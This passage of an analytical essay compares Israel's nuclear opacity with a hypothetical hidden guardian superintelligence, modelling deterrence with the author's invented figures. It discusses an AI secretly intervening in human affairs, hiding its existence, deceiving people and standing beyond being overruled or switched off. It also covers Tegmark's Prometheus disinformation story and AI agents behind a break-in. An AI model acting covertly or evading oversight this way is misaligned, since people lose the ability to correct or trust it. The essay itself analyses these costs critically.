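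Israel's defenders can point out that Israel, unlike Iran, never joined the NPT and so never promised to forgo nuclear weapons. This answers the claim that Israel broke a promise, but not the claim that Washington applies its policy unevenly, since the United States openly acknowledges the weapons of India and Pakistan, which also stayed outside the treaty.

If Israel admitted to having nuclear weapons, American officials would sound more honest, but Israel's neighbours would still face the same weapons. Fahmy argues that the imbalance has driven proliferation in the region and that a declaration would aggravate it. Evron expects a declaration to make Iran's complaint more credible. Disclosure would therefore end the pretence, but the double standard of tolerating Israel's bomb would remain.

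### Washington's half of the silence

Cohen told the Washington Post in 2026 that Israel could not have maintained nuclear opacity for decades without the United States. That dependence gives Washington influence over Israel even if it never threatens to acknowledge the arsenal publicly.

Israel has to secure Washington's cooperation again whenever a new president takes office. Samuel Lewis, a former American ambassador to Israel, said Israelis are never quite sure they can rely on presidential promises, especially when presidents change. Soon after Trump took office in 2017, an Israeli delegation came to the White House to have him sign the letter his predecessors had signed. His aides couldn't find the earlier letters and resented the pressure, according to TRT World's *Israel should declare its nukes*, which relays Entous's reporting.

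Small departures from the usual American language have alarmed Israel. In May 2009 Rose Gottemoeller, an American assistant secretary of state, named Israel among the countries Washington wanted to join the NPT. The following year the United States supported a resolution at an NPT conference that called for regional talks covering Israel's nuclear programme. The Forward reported that Israeli leaders raised the issue repeatedly until President Obama said publicly that American policy had not changed. At a discussion that year Morton Halperin, a former National Security Council official, warned that other countries might find opacity harder to accept if they saw Israel as unhelpful in peace talks.

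### What Washington said in 2026

The war with Iran put more strain on the arrangement. David Sacks, a White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, warned that Israel might consider using a nuclear weapon if the conflict escalated. On 16 March a reporter asked President Trump whether Sacks had told him this. Trump said Sacks had not, and that "Israel would never do that", according to Mediaite's *Trump Shoots Down Advisor’s Claim Israel Might Nuke Iran*. Asianet Newsable's *Trump says Israel 'would never' use nuclear weapon in war with Iran* (2026) cites CNN for the same words.

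Some commentators heard an admission. Nagle (2026), in *President Trump 'Outs' Israel's Nuclear Arsenal*, transcribes the answer as "never use — do that" and argues that Trump caught himself before mentioning Israel's weapons. If Israel had none, Nagle adds, Trump would naturally have answered that it couldn't do such a thing. Trump certainly accepted the premise of the question, but one interrupted phrase is weak evidence that he had changed a policy his administration continued to follow.

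Trump's remark may have mattered more for its assurance that Israel would never use nuclear weapons in this war, which could weaken deterrence by lowering q, the chance of use in the earlier formula. Iran had reason to discount that assurance, because Trump does not control Israel's weapons and anonymous officials in his own administration soon said they worried about a lower threshold for nuclear use.

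On 4 May Joaquin Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asking for candour about Israel's nuclear capabilities. *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity* (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, 2026) presents the letter as part of Congress's duty to be informed about the region's nuclear balance. The signatories asked about uranium enrichment and Israel's red lines. *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons* (Cirincione, 2026) quotes their questions about whether Israel had given assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons and whether there were signs that it had planned to.

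The State Department replied on 1 June that its longstanding policy was not to comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures". It referred the lawmakers to the Israeli government, which does not answer such questions either. The office of Congressman Joaquin Castro called the reply "bizarre" in *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*.

Two days later, at an open hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Castro asked Rubio whether Israel had nuclear weapons. "I think most of the world assesses that they do," Rubio said. He added that Israel had never acknowledged having them and that the United States, as a "feature" of its foreign policy, did not discuss the matter that way either. He said Castro's request for information about red lines was fair and offered to answer more fully in a classified setting.

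Rubio said in public that nearly everyone believes Israel has nuclear weapons, and that American silence is a policy rather than a sign of doubt. This brought the arsenal closer to common knowledge, but it was not an American acknowledgement, because he described only what other people believe.

Israel itself said nothing new. In a speech on 14 July, Netanyahu mentioned a "textile factory" meeting with the head of the atomic energy commission, a joke about the old cover story for Dimona. The joke was meant for people who already knew that story, and he could repeat it without confirming anything. In November the State Department still refused to comment, and neither the White House nor the Israeli prime minister's office responded to CNN.

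The taboo on asking about Israel's nuclear weapons has weakened much more than Israel's refusal to answer. In 2009 an American official caused concern just by naming Israel in connection with the NPT, and Cohen said of the 2026 letter that people had not dared to do that before. But senior Americans have spoken frankly before without ending the policy. The Center for Public Integrity cites Robert Gates as one who did so without being punished, while noting that the bureaucracy is less forgiving of junior officials.

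*The evolution and future of Israeli nuclear ambiguity* argues that the policy has lasted because no other country in the region has the bomb, both American parties support the policy, and the region lacks an established peace. The letter is a sign that support from both parties may be weakening, though only 30 of the House's 435 members signed it, all Democrats. Trump, a Republican, said in November that the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid to Israel because "they no longer need it". Ending the aid would remove one of the US government's reasons for silence, since an acknowledgement could no longer put that aid at legal risk.

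### Four answers to the same question

In *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (1982), the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman argued for open deterrence. He wanted Israel to announce its nuclear weapons and a doctrine for using them, and to withdraw from most of the territory it had occupied in 1967. Israel valued that land partly as a buffer against invading armies, but Feldman thought an explicit nuclear threat could protect the country without it.

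The withdrawal would have made the threat easier to believe. As Sadat seems to have judged in 1973, Israel was very unlikely to use nuclear weapons to keep the Sinai desert, but it might have used them to stop an army approaching Tel Aviv. The historian Shlomo Aronson, quoted by TRT World, attributes Israel's ambiguity to its disputed borders, arguing that nuclear deterrence is meant to protect sovereign territory. Yet Israel later returned Sinai without declaring its weapons, and the peace with Egypt has held. Feldman's plan would also have done little against a raid like the one from Gaza in 2023.

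Cohen favours eventual acknowledgement, mainly for accountability, and thinks Israel should agree on it with the United States first. He also believes openness would improve Israel's standing abroad, since other countries increasingly expect transparency. Fahmy doubts this, because governments that want nuclear weapons to matter less would see a declaration as a more aggressive posture. He would welcome transparency only as part of a commitment to disarm by a fixed date. When the book appeared, the Federation of American Scientists quoted an Israeli atomic energy official, David Danieli, who repeated the pledge not to introduce nuclear weapons and said Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement".

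Louis René Beres is more concerned with credibility. In *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy*, Beres (2026) writes that Israeli law now requires a new government to prepare a national security strategy within 150 days. He urges planners to use the occasion to move towards selective disclosure, which means revealing some facts about the arsenal or its doctrine while keeping the rest secret. He argues that Iran keeps attacking with conventional missiles because Israel cannot make measured nuclear threats while it stays silent about its arsenal.

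Beres thinks an enemy may dismiss weapons that seem too destructive to use. If Iran believed Israel had only bombs that could destroy whole cities, it might doubt that Israel would drop one in response to a missile attack. Evidence of smaller weapons could make the threat more believable. Israel could also disclose that its forces would survive a first strike, and make clear that its missile defences would never prevent it from retaliating.

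The claim about survival is easier to defend. It would discourage a surprise attack, and Israel could make it without revealing where the weapons are. Threatening nuclear use over conventional missiles is much more dangerous, because if Iran fired another salvo, Israel would have to start a nuclear war or back down. Smaller warheads might make that threat more believable, but partly by making nuclear war more likely.

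Beres also says neither history nor logic supports the fear that disclosure would encourage other countries to build bombs, because states act to ensure their survival. But the Arab League's 2009 warning about leaving the NPT is some evidence for that fear. Matthew Kroenig, an American nuclear strategist, told CNN that an Israeli announcement could put more pressure on other countries in the region to follow.

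Evron defends the present policy. He credits conventional forces with most of Israel's deterrence, and thinks a declaration would add little and would harm relations with the United States and Egypt. He would keep the weapons undeclared even if Iran got the bomb, because Iran's leaders already know that Israel has missiles, aircraft and submarines to retaliate with. A paper from an Israeli research institute, *The Value of Nuclear Ambiguity in the Face of a Nuclear Iran*, agrees that ending the policy would not benefit Israel in that case, and says the region's history proves that the policy has succeeded. That claim is too strong, because the same history has several other explanations. Evron's argument depends only on the weaker claim that an announcement would not deter much more than silence does.

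Evron's case is also the most convincing on deterrence, because none of the attacks Israel has suffered seems to have happened because it hadn't announced its nuclear capability. His case does not address Cohen's complaint about democracy. But Cohen's first reforms would preserve official silence, so Israel could adopt them and still follow Evron's advice in its dealings with other countries.

### Why disclosure is hard to reverse

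A government can disclose its arsenal at any time but can't reverse the disclosure. If Israel declared its weapons in January and went back to refusing comment in June, Egypt's parliament and the US Congress could still act on the January statement.

Ehud Olmert's 2006 remark did less damage than a formal declaration would, because his aides could explain it away and other governments were willing not to pursue it. Those governments could hardly ignore a formal declaration, especially one that included technical evidence. Israel could still get rid of the weapons, as South Africa did, but it would then have to prove they were gone.

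An admission would also raise questions about the past. American officials would face pressure to explain what they knew, including whether Israel's programme had used hundreds of pounds of highly enriched uranium that went missing from a plant in Pennsylvania in the 1960s. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary cited by Egypt Independent, officials at Dimona walled off the lift to the underground plutonium plant before American visitors arrived. Once the two governments began discussing this history officially, they would find it hard to limit disclosure to a single sentence about the present arsenal.

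Israel has a reason to wait because disclosure is hard to reverse. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Iran will get the bomb, in which case disclosure would be worth 20 to Israel, and a 70% chance that it won't, in which case disclosure would be worth −5. Disclosing now has an average value of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5, or 2.5. Waiting, and disclosing only if Iran gets the bomb, has an average value of 0.3 × 20, or 6. Disclosing now is better than never disclosing, but waiting is better still because it avoids a loss that Israel could not undo.

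This calculation assumes that Israel would lose nothing by waiting and could still disclose in time. A declaration made during a crisis might look like preparation for a nuclear strike, and an enemy might have only hours to decide what it meant. The argument for waiting is also weaker if disclosure would bring immediate benefits. If Cohen is right about Israeli democracy, the country will lack proper public oversight for as long as it stays silent.

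Smaller steps are easier to reverse. The Knesset could repeal a law on the atomic energy commission, and the censor could tighten rules that proved too loose, although neither could undo what newspapers had already printed. A stated red line is harder to withdraw, because if Israel threatened a nuclear response to chemical attacks and later dropped the threat, an enemy might take the change as permission to use chemical weapons.

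## Whether a hidden guardian superintelligence could deter on suspicion alone

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagines a "protector god", a superintelligence that protects people without letting them know it is there. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises this and the book's eleven other possible futures.

In this scenario the AI is practically all-knowing and all-powerful. It watches everything people do and makes many small changes that they take for chance. In one of Tegmark's examples, such an AI works out in the 1930s what Hitler is planning and quietly gives him a fatal stroke. It could prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that people would attribute to luck, or give them ideas for useful inventions while they slept.

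In Tegmark's scenario, the AI hides because the people it protects are happier if they feel in control of their own lives. It hides well enough that "many humans even doubt its existence", which implies that some suspect it, so it falls somewhere between a secret guardian and an opaque one.

Tegmark gives three objections to the scenario. Some religious people may dislike an AI that tries to outdo their god or interferes with a divine plan. The AI also has to let some preventable suffering happen, since preventing all of it would reveal the AI's existence. He compares this to the film *The Imitation Game*, in which British codebreakers know about German submarine attacks in advance but act on only a fraction of them. Finally, people would have much worse technology than the AI, because it could only hint at inventions they were able to understand, and it might hold back their progress to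 stay undetected.

No hidden guardian superintelligence exists. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders wrote about superintelligence as something companies had yet to build. Elon Musk had claimed eight days earlier that it had already arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. Even if Musk were right, a very capable AI would not necessarily be a hidden protector. Applying Israel's experience to a guardian is therefore an argument by analogy. The calculations below are the author's own and use invented numbers.

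### What deterrence would add to prevention

A guardian that could quietly stop every catastrophe would not need to deter anyone, because plotters would fail whatever they believed. Tegmark's protector god likewise protects people by intervening, and Tegmark does not suggest that anyone's fear of it helps.

Deterrence matters more if the guardian sometimes fails. Suppose it stops 99% of plots to release a deadly virus, and people attempt 100 such plots over a century. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If four out of five plotters gave up because they suspected a guardian existed, leaving 20 attempts, that chance would fall to about 18%.

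Prevention could also be harmful or difficult even when it works. To stop a virus, the guardian might have to wreck a laboratory that also makes vaccines. To stop a nuclear war, it might have to disable thousands of missiles within minutes, some of them on submarines. It would be easier, safer and less harmful if the plotters never started.

But deterrence works only on people who are making a choice. Nobody chooses an accidental nuclear war, so the guardian would have to prevent one directly, although fear of the guardian might make people more careful with their weapons.

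Secret punishment doesn't deter other people either. If the guardian had killed Hitler by causing a stroke in 1935, his doctors would have recorded a natural death, and the next dictator would have learned nothing from it. The guardian would have the same problem as the Soviet Perimeter system, which could not deter anyone who had never heard of it.

Some forms of sabotage would not deter even the people whose work they ruined. Tegmark describes another AI, the "Gatekeeper", whose only goal is to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. It would first spread ideas about the value of human self-determination, then try to discourage or distract researchers who carried on, and finally sabotage them. It might erase their progress from their computers and their own memories. They would then not remember getting close, so they would have no reason to think the next attempt would fail.

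### How a benevolent guardian could punish

The earlier formula also applies to a guardian. The guardian's threat deters a plot when p × q is greater than G / (G + L), where p is the chance that the guardian exists and q is the chance that it would punish that particular plot.

In the nuclear example, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000 put the threshold at about 1%. A benevolent guardian would presumably threaten something much milder than nuclear ruin, perhaps emptying a plotter's bank account or sending evidence to the police. If the plotter's loss were 20, the threshold would be 10 / 30, or about 33%. The guardian's threat would therefore need at least a one in three chance of being carried out, while a nuclear state can deter with a threat that almost certainly won't be.

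Faint suspicion could not make punishment seem that likely. If people are only 1% sure that the guardian exists, they will think punishment at most 1% likely, even if they are certain that a real guardian would punish them. To deter them, the punishment would have to inflict a loss of at least 990, which is nearly as bad as the nuclear ruin that the guardian was meant to avoid threatening.

Unlike a nuclear state, the guardian could punish a plotter without killing his neighbours. Israel could not have done that to Hamas with a nuclear weapon. The guardian would therefore have less reason to hold back, so plotters might think q was very high. If they put q at 90%, the guardian could deter them once they were about 37% sure it existed.

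The guardian could also punish more severely, for example by causing a fatal stroke, which is about as bad for the victim as a nuclear explosion but spares everyone else. But a guardian that kills people for what they intend would frighten many who intend no harm, such as scientists who study dangerous viruses to develop treatments. The threat of death would also do little to deter attackers who expect to die anyway.

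### How certain failure must look

Deterrence by denial seems a better fit for a guardian, because it can work on people who are willing to die, as long as they want their plot to succeed. But if trying takes little effort, it will deter them only if they think success is very unlikely.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and success pays $10. At a 10% chance of success, the average gain just covers the cost, so people stop trying only when they think failure is at least 90% likely. Similarly, a thief may walk down a street trying car doors even though he expects nearly all of them to be locked, because each try takes little effort and carries little risk.

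The plotter's belief in the guardian has to be nearly as strong. Suppose 30% of plots would fail without a guardian and all of them would fail with one. The expected chance of failure is then

0.3 + 0.7 × p,

which reaches 90% only when p is about 86%. That is far more than a suspicion.

Expensive plots are easier to deter. If the attempt cost 5 instead of 1, a 50% chance of failure would be enough to deter it, so p would need to be only about 29%. A government that must spend years and billions on a weapons programme has more to lose from a failed attempt than a few people with a rented laboratory. The guardian would therefore deter governments more easily than small groups, which may also be harder to watch.

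Denial and mild punishment also work better together than separately. Return to the attempt that costs 1, and suppose that the guardian always stops the plot and then imposes a loss of 20. The plotter pays 1 in any case. If there is no guardian, he has a 70% chance of gaining 10, and if there is one, he loses 20. On average the attempt brings

7 × (1 − p) − 20 × p − 1,

which is below zero once p is more than about 22%. The mild punishment has cut the required belief from 86% to 22%. Only a plotter who minds the punishment would respond to it, of course.

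Tegmark's guardian would deter less well than these figures suggest because it deliberately allows some harm to stay hidden. If it stopped only half of all plots, even a plotter who was certain that it existed would expect to fail just 65% of the time, and an attempt that took little effort would still be worth making. To deter him, the guardian would have to stop about 86% of plots and make him certain that it existed.

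*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states openly threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects. It argues that no state will dare to seize a monopoly on advanced AI if it expects its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. It recommends that governments communicate clearly how they would escalate and allow more transparency into data centres. The proposal is not evidence that such threats work, but it assumes they must be explicit even between governments that already watch each other closely.

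Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this kind of deterrence mainly for the major powers. They would instead keep advanced chips and the most powerful AI models away from terrorists. One possible reason for treating the two differently is that a superpower loses an enormous investment if its data centres stop working, while a terrorist group may lose very little in a failed attempt.

### What people could learn from failed plots

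If a guardian never announced itself, people would have to infer its existence from what it did. A run of unexplained failures would be the obvious clue.

Suppose people start out 1% sure that there is a guardian, as if ten of 1,000 possible worlds had one. Suppose also that every plot fails in a world with a guardian, and 30% fail in a world without one. After one failed plot, the worlds consistent with what has happened are all ten with a guardian and about 297 of the 990 without one, so credence in a guardian rises to about 3% (10 out of 307). After four independent failures, only about eight of the worlds without a guardian remain, and credence is about 55%.

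| Failures in a row | Credence that a guardian exists | Expected chance that the next plot fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% |
| 5 | 81% | 86% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% |

With these numbers, denial alone deters the cheap plot after six failures and the expensive one after four. If people also fear the mild punishment, three failures are enough to deter the cheap plot. Nothing would deter the first few plotters, so the guardian would have to stop them all itself. Israel, by contrast, did not need its enemies to attack and fail before they believed it had the bomb.

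The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A sceptic who initially put the chance of a guardian at one in a million would still be more than 99.9% sure after four failures that none existed, and would need twelve failures to think a guardian more likely than not. How often plots fail without a guardian matters just as much. If 90% of them do, four more failures raise the estimated chance of a guardian from 1% to only about 1.5%.

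Real plots often fail for mundane reasons. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo and killed nobody, largely because it had used a harmless strain of the kind used to vaccinate animals. If people had already suspected that a guardian superintelligence existed, some might have credited it with stopping the attack.

The failures also have to be independent. If four groups bought the same useless strain from the same supplier, their failures have one cause and are hardly stronger evidence than a single failure. Credence should then rise to about 3%, not the 55% that four independent failures would justify. Even a 10% chance that all four groups relied on the same bad instructions would limit credence to only about 9%.

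A successful plot would undo most of the suspicion. Suppose people think a guardian would stop 99% of plots. Four failed plots would make them about 55% sure that it existed, and one success after that would lower that to about 2%. Suspicion of a nuclear arsenal is less fragile. Egypt's attack in 1973 did not make anyone think that Israel had no nuclear weapons, because Israel's reluctance to use them could explain the attack.

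People would also consider human explanations, since secret services infiltrate plots and sabotage laboratories too. Suppose they start out 5% sure that a secret service is stopping every plot and 1% sure that a guardian is. After four failures they should be about 74% sure of the secret service and only about 15% sure of the guardian.

The distinction may not matter to a plotter, though. In that example, he should expect the next plot to fail about 92% of the time, which is enough to deter even an attempt that requires little of him. He gives up because he expects to fail, and he may be wrong about what stopped the earlier plots. A secret guardian could therefore discourage people if they saw enough plots fail and concluded that mass murder was harder than it looked, though it could not deter them by making them fear it.

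All of this assumes that people hear about the failures. A group whose cultures die will rarely announce it, so the next group may never know. Interventions that stop a plot before anyone outside it notices would therefore add least to the guardian's reputation.

### Whether it could stay unsuspected

The same evidence could also make it hard for the guardian to hide. Each failed plot makes chance a less likely explanation, and an AI that kept intervening for decades would leave a long record for statisticians to study. It could give the failures different, ordinary causes, but investigators might still wonder why no plot ever succeeded.

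In the story that opens Tegmark's book, a team at a technology company hides a rapidly improving AI called Prometheus. *The Last Invention of Man*, an extract from the book published in Nautilus, describes how the team at first limits the AI's earnings from online piecework to about $1 million a day, because more would attract attention. Within months the team's media business has grown so fast that outsiders start to speculate about a powerful AI, so the team runs a disinformation campaign and hires real screenwriters as cover. The story is fiction, so it can't show how well such a campaign would work, but it illustrates the choice between limiting what a hidden AI does and having to explain away more of its effects.

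Present AI agents are a poor guide to a superintelligence, but some have been found out quickly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI had traced it to its own agents by 20 July.

To deter plotters, a hidden guardian would have to raise enough suspicion to frighten them, but not enough for anyone to establish that it exists. It could leave hints, as Israel arguably did when it cleared the photograph of a surfaced submarine. But hoaxers could also leave hints, as could a government that wanted its enemies to think a guardian was protecting it.

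### What Israel's enemies know that plotters would not

Suspicion of Israel began with the plutonium plant at Dimona, which had few innocent uses. A guardian would presumably need data centres full of chips, but companies already run many of these for ordinary customers. In the extract in Nautilus, the Prometheus team builds its own and describes them to local people as "green data centers". Even the staff think they are running a commercial service. This is a far better cover story than Israel's claim that Dimona was a textile factory, because a data centre that runs a guardian could look exactly like one that doesn't.

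People also know who owns Israel's arsenal. When an Israeli official refuses to comment, listeners can take the refusal as some evidence that the weapons exist, since a government without nuclear weapons would usually say so. With a guardian, there may be nobody to ask, especially if it controls itself. People could then infer nothing from silence, because there would be the same silence if no guardian existed.

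If people suspected that a particular country owned the guardian, they would find its existence more believable but trust it less. If they thought it belonged to the United States, China would have reason to see it as an American weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that governments may consider sabotage or attacks on data centres if they fear a rival is close to a decisive advantage in AI. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Suspicion would be most dangerous before the guardian could protect itself, as it was for Dimona in the same period.

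Even without a published red line, Israel's enemies have some idea of when it might use nuclear weapons, because they can assume that almost any state would fight to avoid destruction. A guardian's purposes would be much harder to guess, and failed plots might reveal only some of them. Suppose that three secret attempts to build a superintelligence had collapsed. The protector god might have stopped them, but so might the Gatekeeper, which in Tegmark's description would not try to prevent human extinction from causes other than superintelligence. Someone planning to release a virus would have good reason to fear the protector god but no reason to fear the Gatekeeper.

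The harm that Israel could do is familiar as well. Most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, and a general can estimate what one bomb would do to his capital. By contrast, people do not agree on what a superintelligence is. El Cronista reports that when Musk made his claim in November 2026, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Alexandr Wang, one of the three strategists who proposed threats of sabotage and now the head of AI at Meta, described superintelligence that same month as approaching. A plotter who suspected that a guardian existed could imagine its response as anything from a broken freezer to his own death. Some plotters might find this uncertainty more frightening than a known danger, but others would find it easier to dismiss, because they had never seen a guardian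 hurt anyone.

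## What hiding would cost a guardian, compared with openness

Scientists, soldiers and governments with no wish to cause a catastrophe would have to guess what a hidden guardian might do, just as plotters would, and much of the harm from hiding would fall on them. Nobody has ever lived under such a guardian, so this harm can only be inferred from how threats, rules and secret weapons work among humans.

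### Rules that nobody has published

On a road with speed cameras but no posted speed limit, nervous drivers would drive well below any likely limit, while bolder ones would go a little faster each day until a camera flashed. A guardian that never said what it forbade would probably cause both reactions.

The caution would fall mostly on the wrong people, because a vague threat can stop a lot of useful research before it is strong enough to stop any attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone the guardian punishes loses 200. By the earlier formula, a researcher who values a vaccine experiment at 10 should drop it if she thinks the chance of being punished is above about 5%. A fanatic who values his plot at 1,000 should carry on unless he thinks that chance is above about 83%.

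People who wanted to find the limit could approach it in small steps. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from an American research institute on deterring dangerous AI projects, calls this "salami slicing" and notes that it makes a response hard to justify at any point. A group that wanted a deadly virus might first grow a harmless one, then a mild one, then something worse. If nothing went wrong, its members would conclude that the guardian allowed such work or did not exist. If their cultures died at the fourth step, they would have a rough idea of where the limit was.

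Published rules would show plotters how far they could safely go, but a declared guardian could allow for this by setting its red lines well short of catastrophe. For example, it could ban keeping certain viruses without a licence.

### Nobody to ask

An opaque guardian could not promise to leave innocent people alone, because making a promise would mean acknowledging that it existed. These people would have to infer from its past behaviour that it meant them no harm, and they would not see most of that behaviour. Anyone who expected punishment whatever they did would have little reason to comply, as Saddam Hussein's case suggests.

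A hidden guardian could not correct misunderstandings either. If a freezer failed at a vaccine laboratory, the staff might take this as a sign of the guardian's disapproval and abandon their work. The guardian could quietly make their next experiment go well, but they would have no way to know that this was a message.

Impostors would be even harder to deal with. A blackmailer could write to the same laboratory, claim to be the guardian and demand that it close. A government could blame the guardian for its own sabotage of a rival. The police might catch some of these people, but they could not clear the guardian in the cases they failed to solve.

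A declared guardian could sign its messages. A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret key, so people could ignore any threat that lacked the guardian's signature. A hidden guardian could also sign messages, but the signatures would prove only that the messages all came from the same sender. To show that it was the sender, the guardian would have to sign a message predicting something no human could do and then do it, which would amount to an acknowledgement.

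### Decisions that nobody can contest

Suppose the guardian mistakes a cancer laboratory for a weapons laboratory and ruins ten years of work. The scientists would blame bad luck or each other. They could not appeal or ask for compensation, because they would not know that anyone had made a decision. The guardian might also take longer to discover its mistake, since the scientists, who could best point it out, would not know about it.

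Israelis know little about how their government manages its nuclear weapons, but they can vote out the prime minister responsible for them. People living under a hidden guardian could debate whether they wanted one only as a hypothetical, and they could not consent to its protection or refuse it.

Declaring the guardian would not be enough to make it accountable. If nobody could overrule it or switch it off, people could only complain to it. To hold it to account, they would also need some arrangement that it accepted even when it disagreed, such as a court whose rulings it obeyed. Such a court could operate only if people knew the guardian existed.

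### When the secret comes out

A guardian that hides for long enough will probably be found. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, it is about 64% over fifty years. People would then have to reconsider much of what they thought they knew. They might wonder which deaths had been natural, which elections had been fair and which scientific ideas had failed on their merits. The guardian could answer truthfully, but it would be asking them to trust an AI that had deceived them all their lives.

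Vanunu's photographs did Israel limited damage because most governments already suspected what they showed. Exposure would likewise do less damage to an opaque guardian than to a secret one. It could still do more damage than it did to Israel, because a guardian's secret might involve every hospital and laboratory in the world rather than one desert complex. A declared guardian could also lose people's trust by breaking its own rules, but people would already know it existed.

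### Why states might attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance however the bid would turn out, because a rival that controlled a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and a superintelligence that escaped control could endanger every country. In order of escalation, the possible responses range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

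Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate such attacks. They argue that the threat can deter rivals only if each side's readiness to carry it out is common knowledge. They also warn that rumours alone could spark fear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff of this kind may arise by default, and adds that it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

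Critics doubt that either condition would hold. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and a state might hide its data centres underground. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Sabotage would also be very risky. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer to live with an American lead.

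MIRI objects that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can replace a corrupted model with an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. If the threat of delay is not enough to deter a rival, a state would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar danger if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack. Rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

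*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome, and that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. Hendrycks has also proposed a clearer red line, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months and to be visible to rivals, though MIRI notes that others think it could happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

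These criticisms are good reasons to doubt that threats of sabotage would stop an AI race, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would try sabotage, and even a failed attempt could be dangerous. MIRI's essay mentions war games in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, though neither side managed to stop the other.

### Whether they would attack an AI that no state owns

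A guardian without an owner would not be any country's bid for dominance, but governments would have to believe that it had no owner. The guardian could not tell them so while it stayed hidden, and they would probably suspect first that it belonged to a rival.

Even if governments believed it, they would not be much reassured. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence outside human control is the other outcome worth preventing by sabotage. An ownerless guardian would fit that description, however kind its intentions were. Rival governments might even have a reason to attack it together, since none of them would gain more than the others from leaving it alone. A long public record of preventing disasters might change their minds, but a hidden guardian would not have one.

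The threat of retaliation would work differently too. MAIM is meant to restrain governments, which have cities and economies to lose. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it. An ownerless guardian raises the same problem, because it would have no capital city to threaten. States could only try to destroy it, and they would probably fail if it were as capable as the word "superintelligence" implies.

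A government that suspected a guardian existed but did not know where it was might do great harm trying to destroy it. It might bomb unrelated data centres, or attack the country it thought controlled the guardian. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Hiding would therefore move some of the danger from the guardian to innocent people.

Sabotage might still succeed early on, while the guardian depended on a few buildings and a team of engineers. The engineers' intention to protect humanity would make little difference, since their rivals would have only their word for it.

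### What hiding would protect

The best argument for hiding is that people might live better without knowing. The AI in Tegmark's "protector god" scenario hides so that people can feel in control of their lives. Similarly, a parent might secretly follow a child who is walking to school for the first time, so that she gains confidence from believing she made the trip alone. But the parent can stop when the child grows up, while a guardian that planned to hide forever would always be treating adults as children. An opaque guardian would also lose much of the benefit of hiding, because people who half believed in it might feel watched without ever being able to find out whether they were.

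Not knowing about a guardian would also give people more reason to maintain their other defences. If governments expected a guardian to stop any epidemic, some would close their disease laboratories to save money, and everyone would be worse off if the guardian missed an epidemic.

A hidden guardian would also give its opponents no clear target. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that some methods work only while the enemy is unaware of them. It describes how the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and told nobody, because the Soviets could have made the submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States lost much of this ability and took years to recover some of it. If a guardian found plotters by reading their orders to chemical suppliers, it would likewise have good reason to keep the method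 secret.

Silence would also spare governments a difficult choice, as Israel's silence does. If the guardian announced that it could disable every nuclear missile on earth, each nuclear power would have to decide whether to accept this, negotiate or resist, and its citizens would demand to know which. Generals would ask for money to rebuild what they had lost. As long as the guardian stayed silent, a president could privately believe it had this ability and carry on as before.

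Silence about a guardian would be less stable than the silence about Israel's bomb, because anyone might break it, not just a few governments. Many people would want to, since exposing a guardian would be the most important discovery in history.

### A tracker that thieves knew about

Most of the drawbacks described so far come from hiding the guardian's existence and rules, while the submarine example is a reason to hide its methods. A guardian could therefore announce its existence and rules without explaining how it works. LoJack, a car tracker, shows how well a partly hidden defence can deter.

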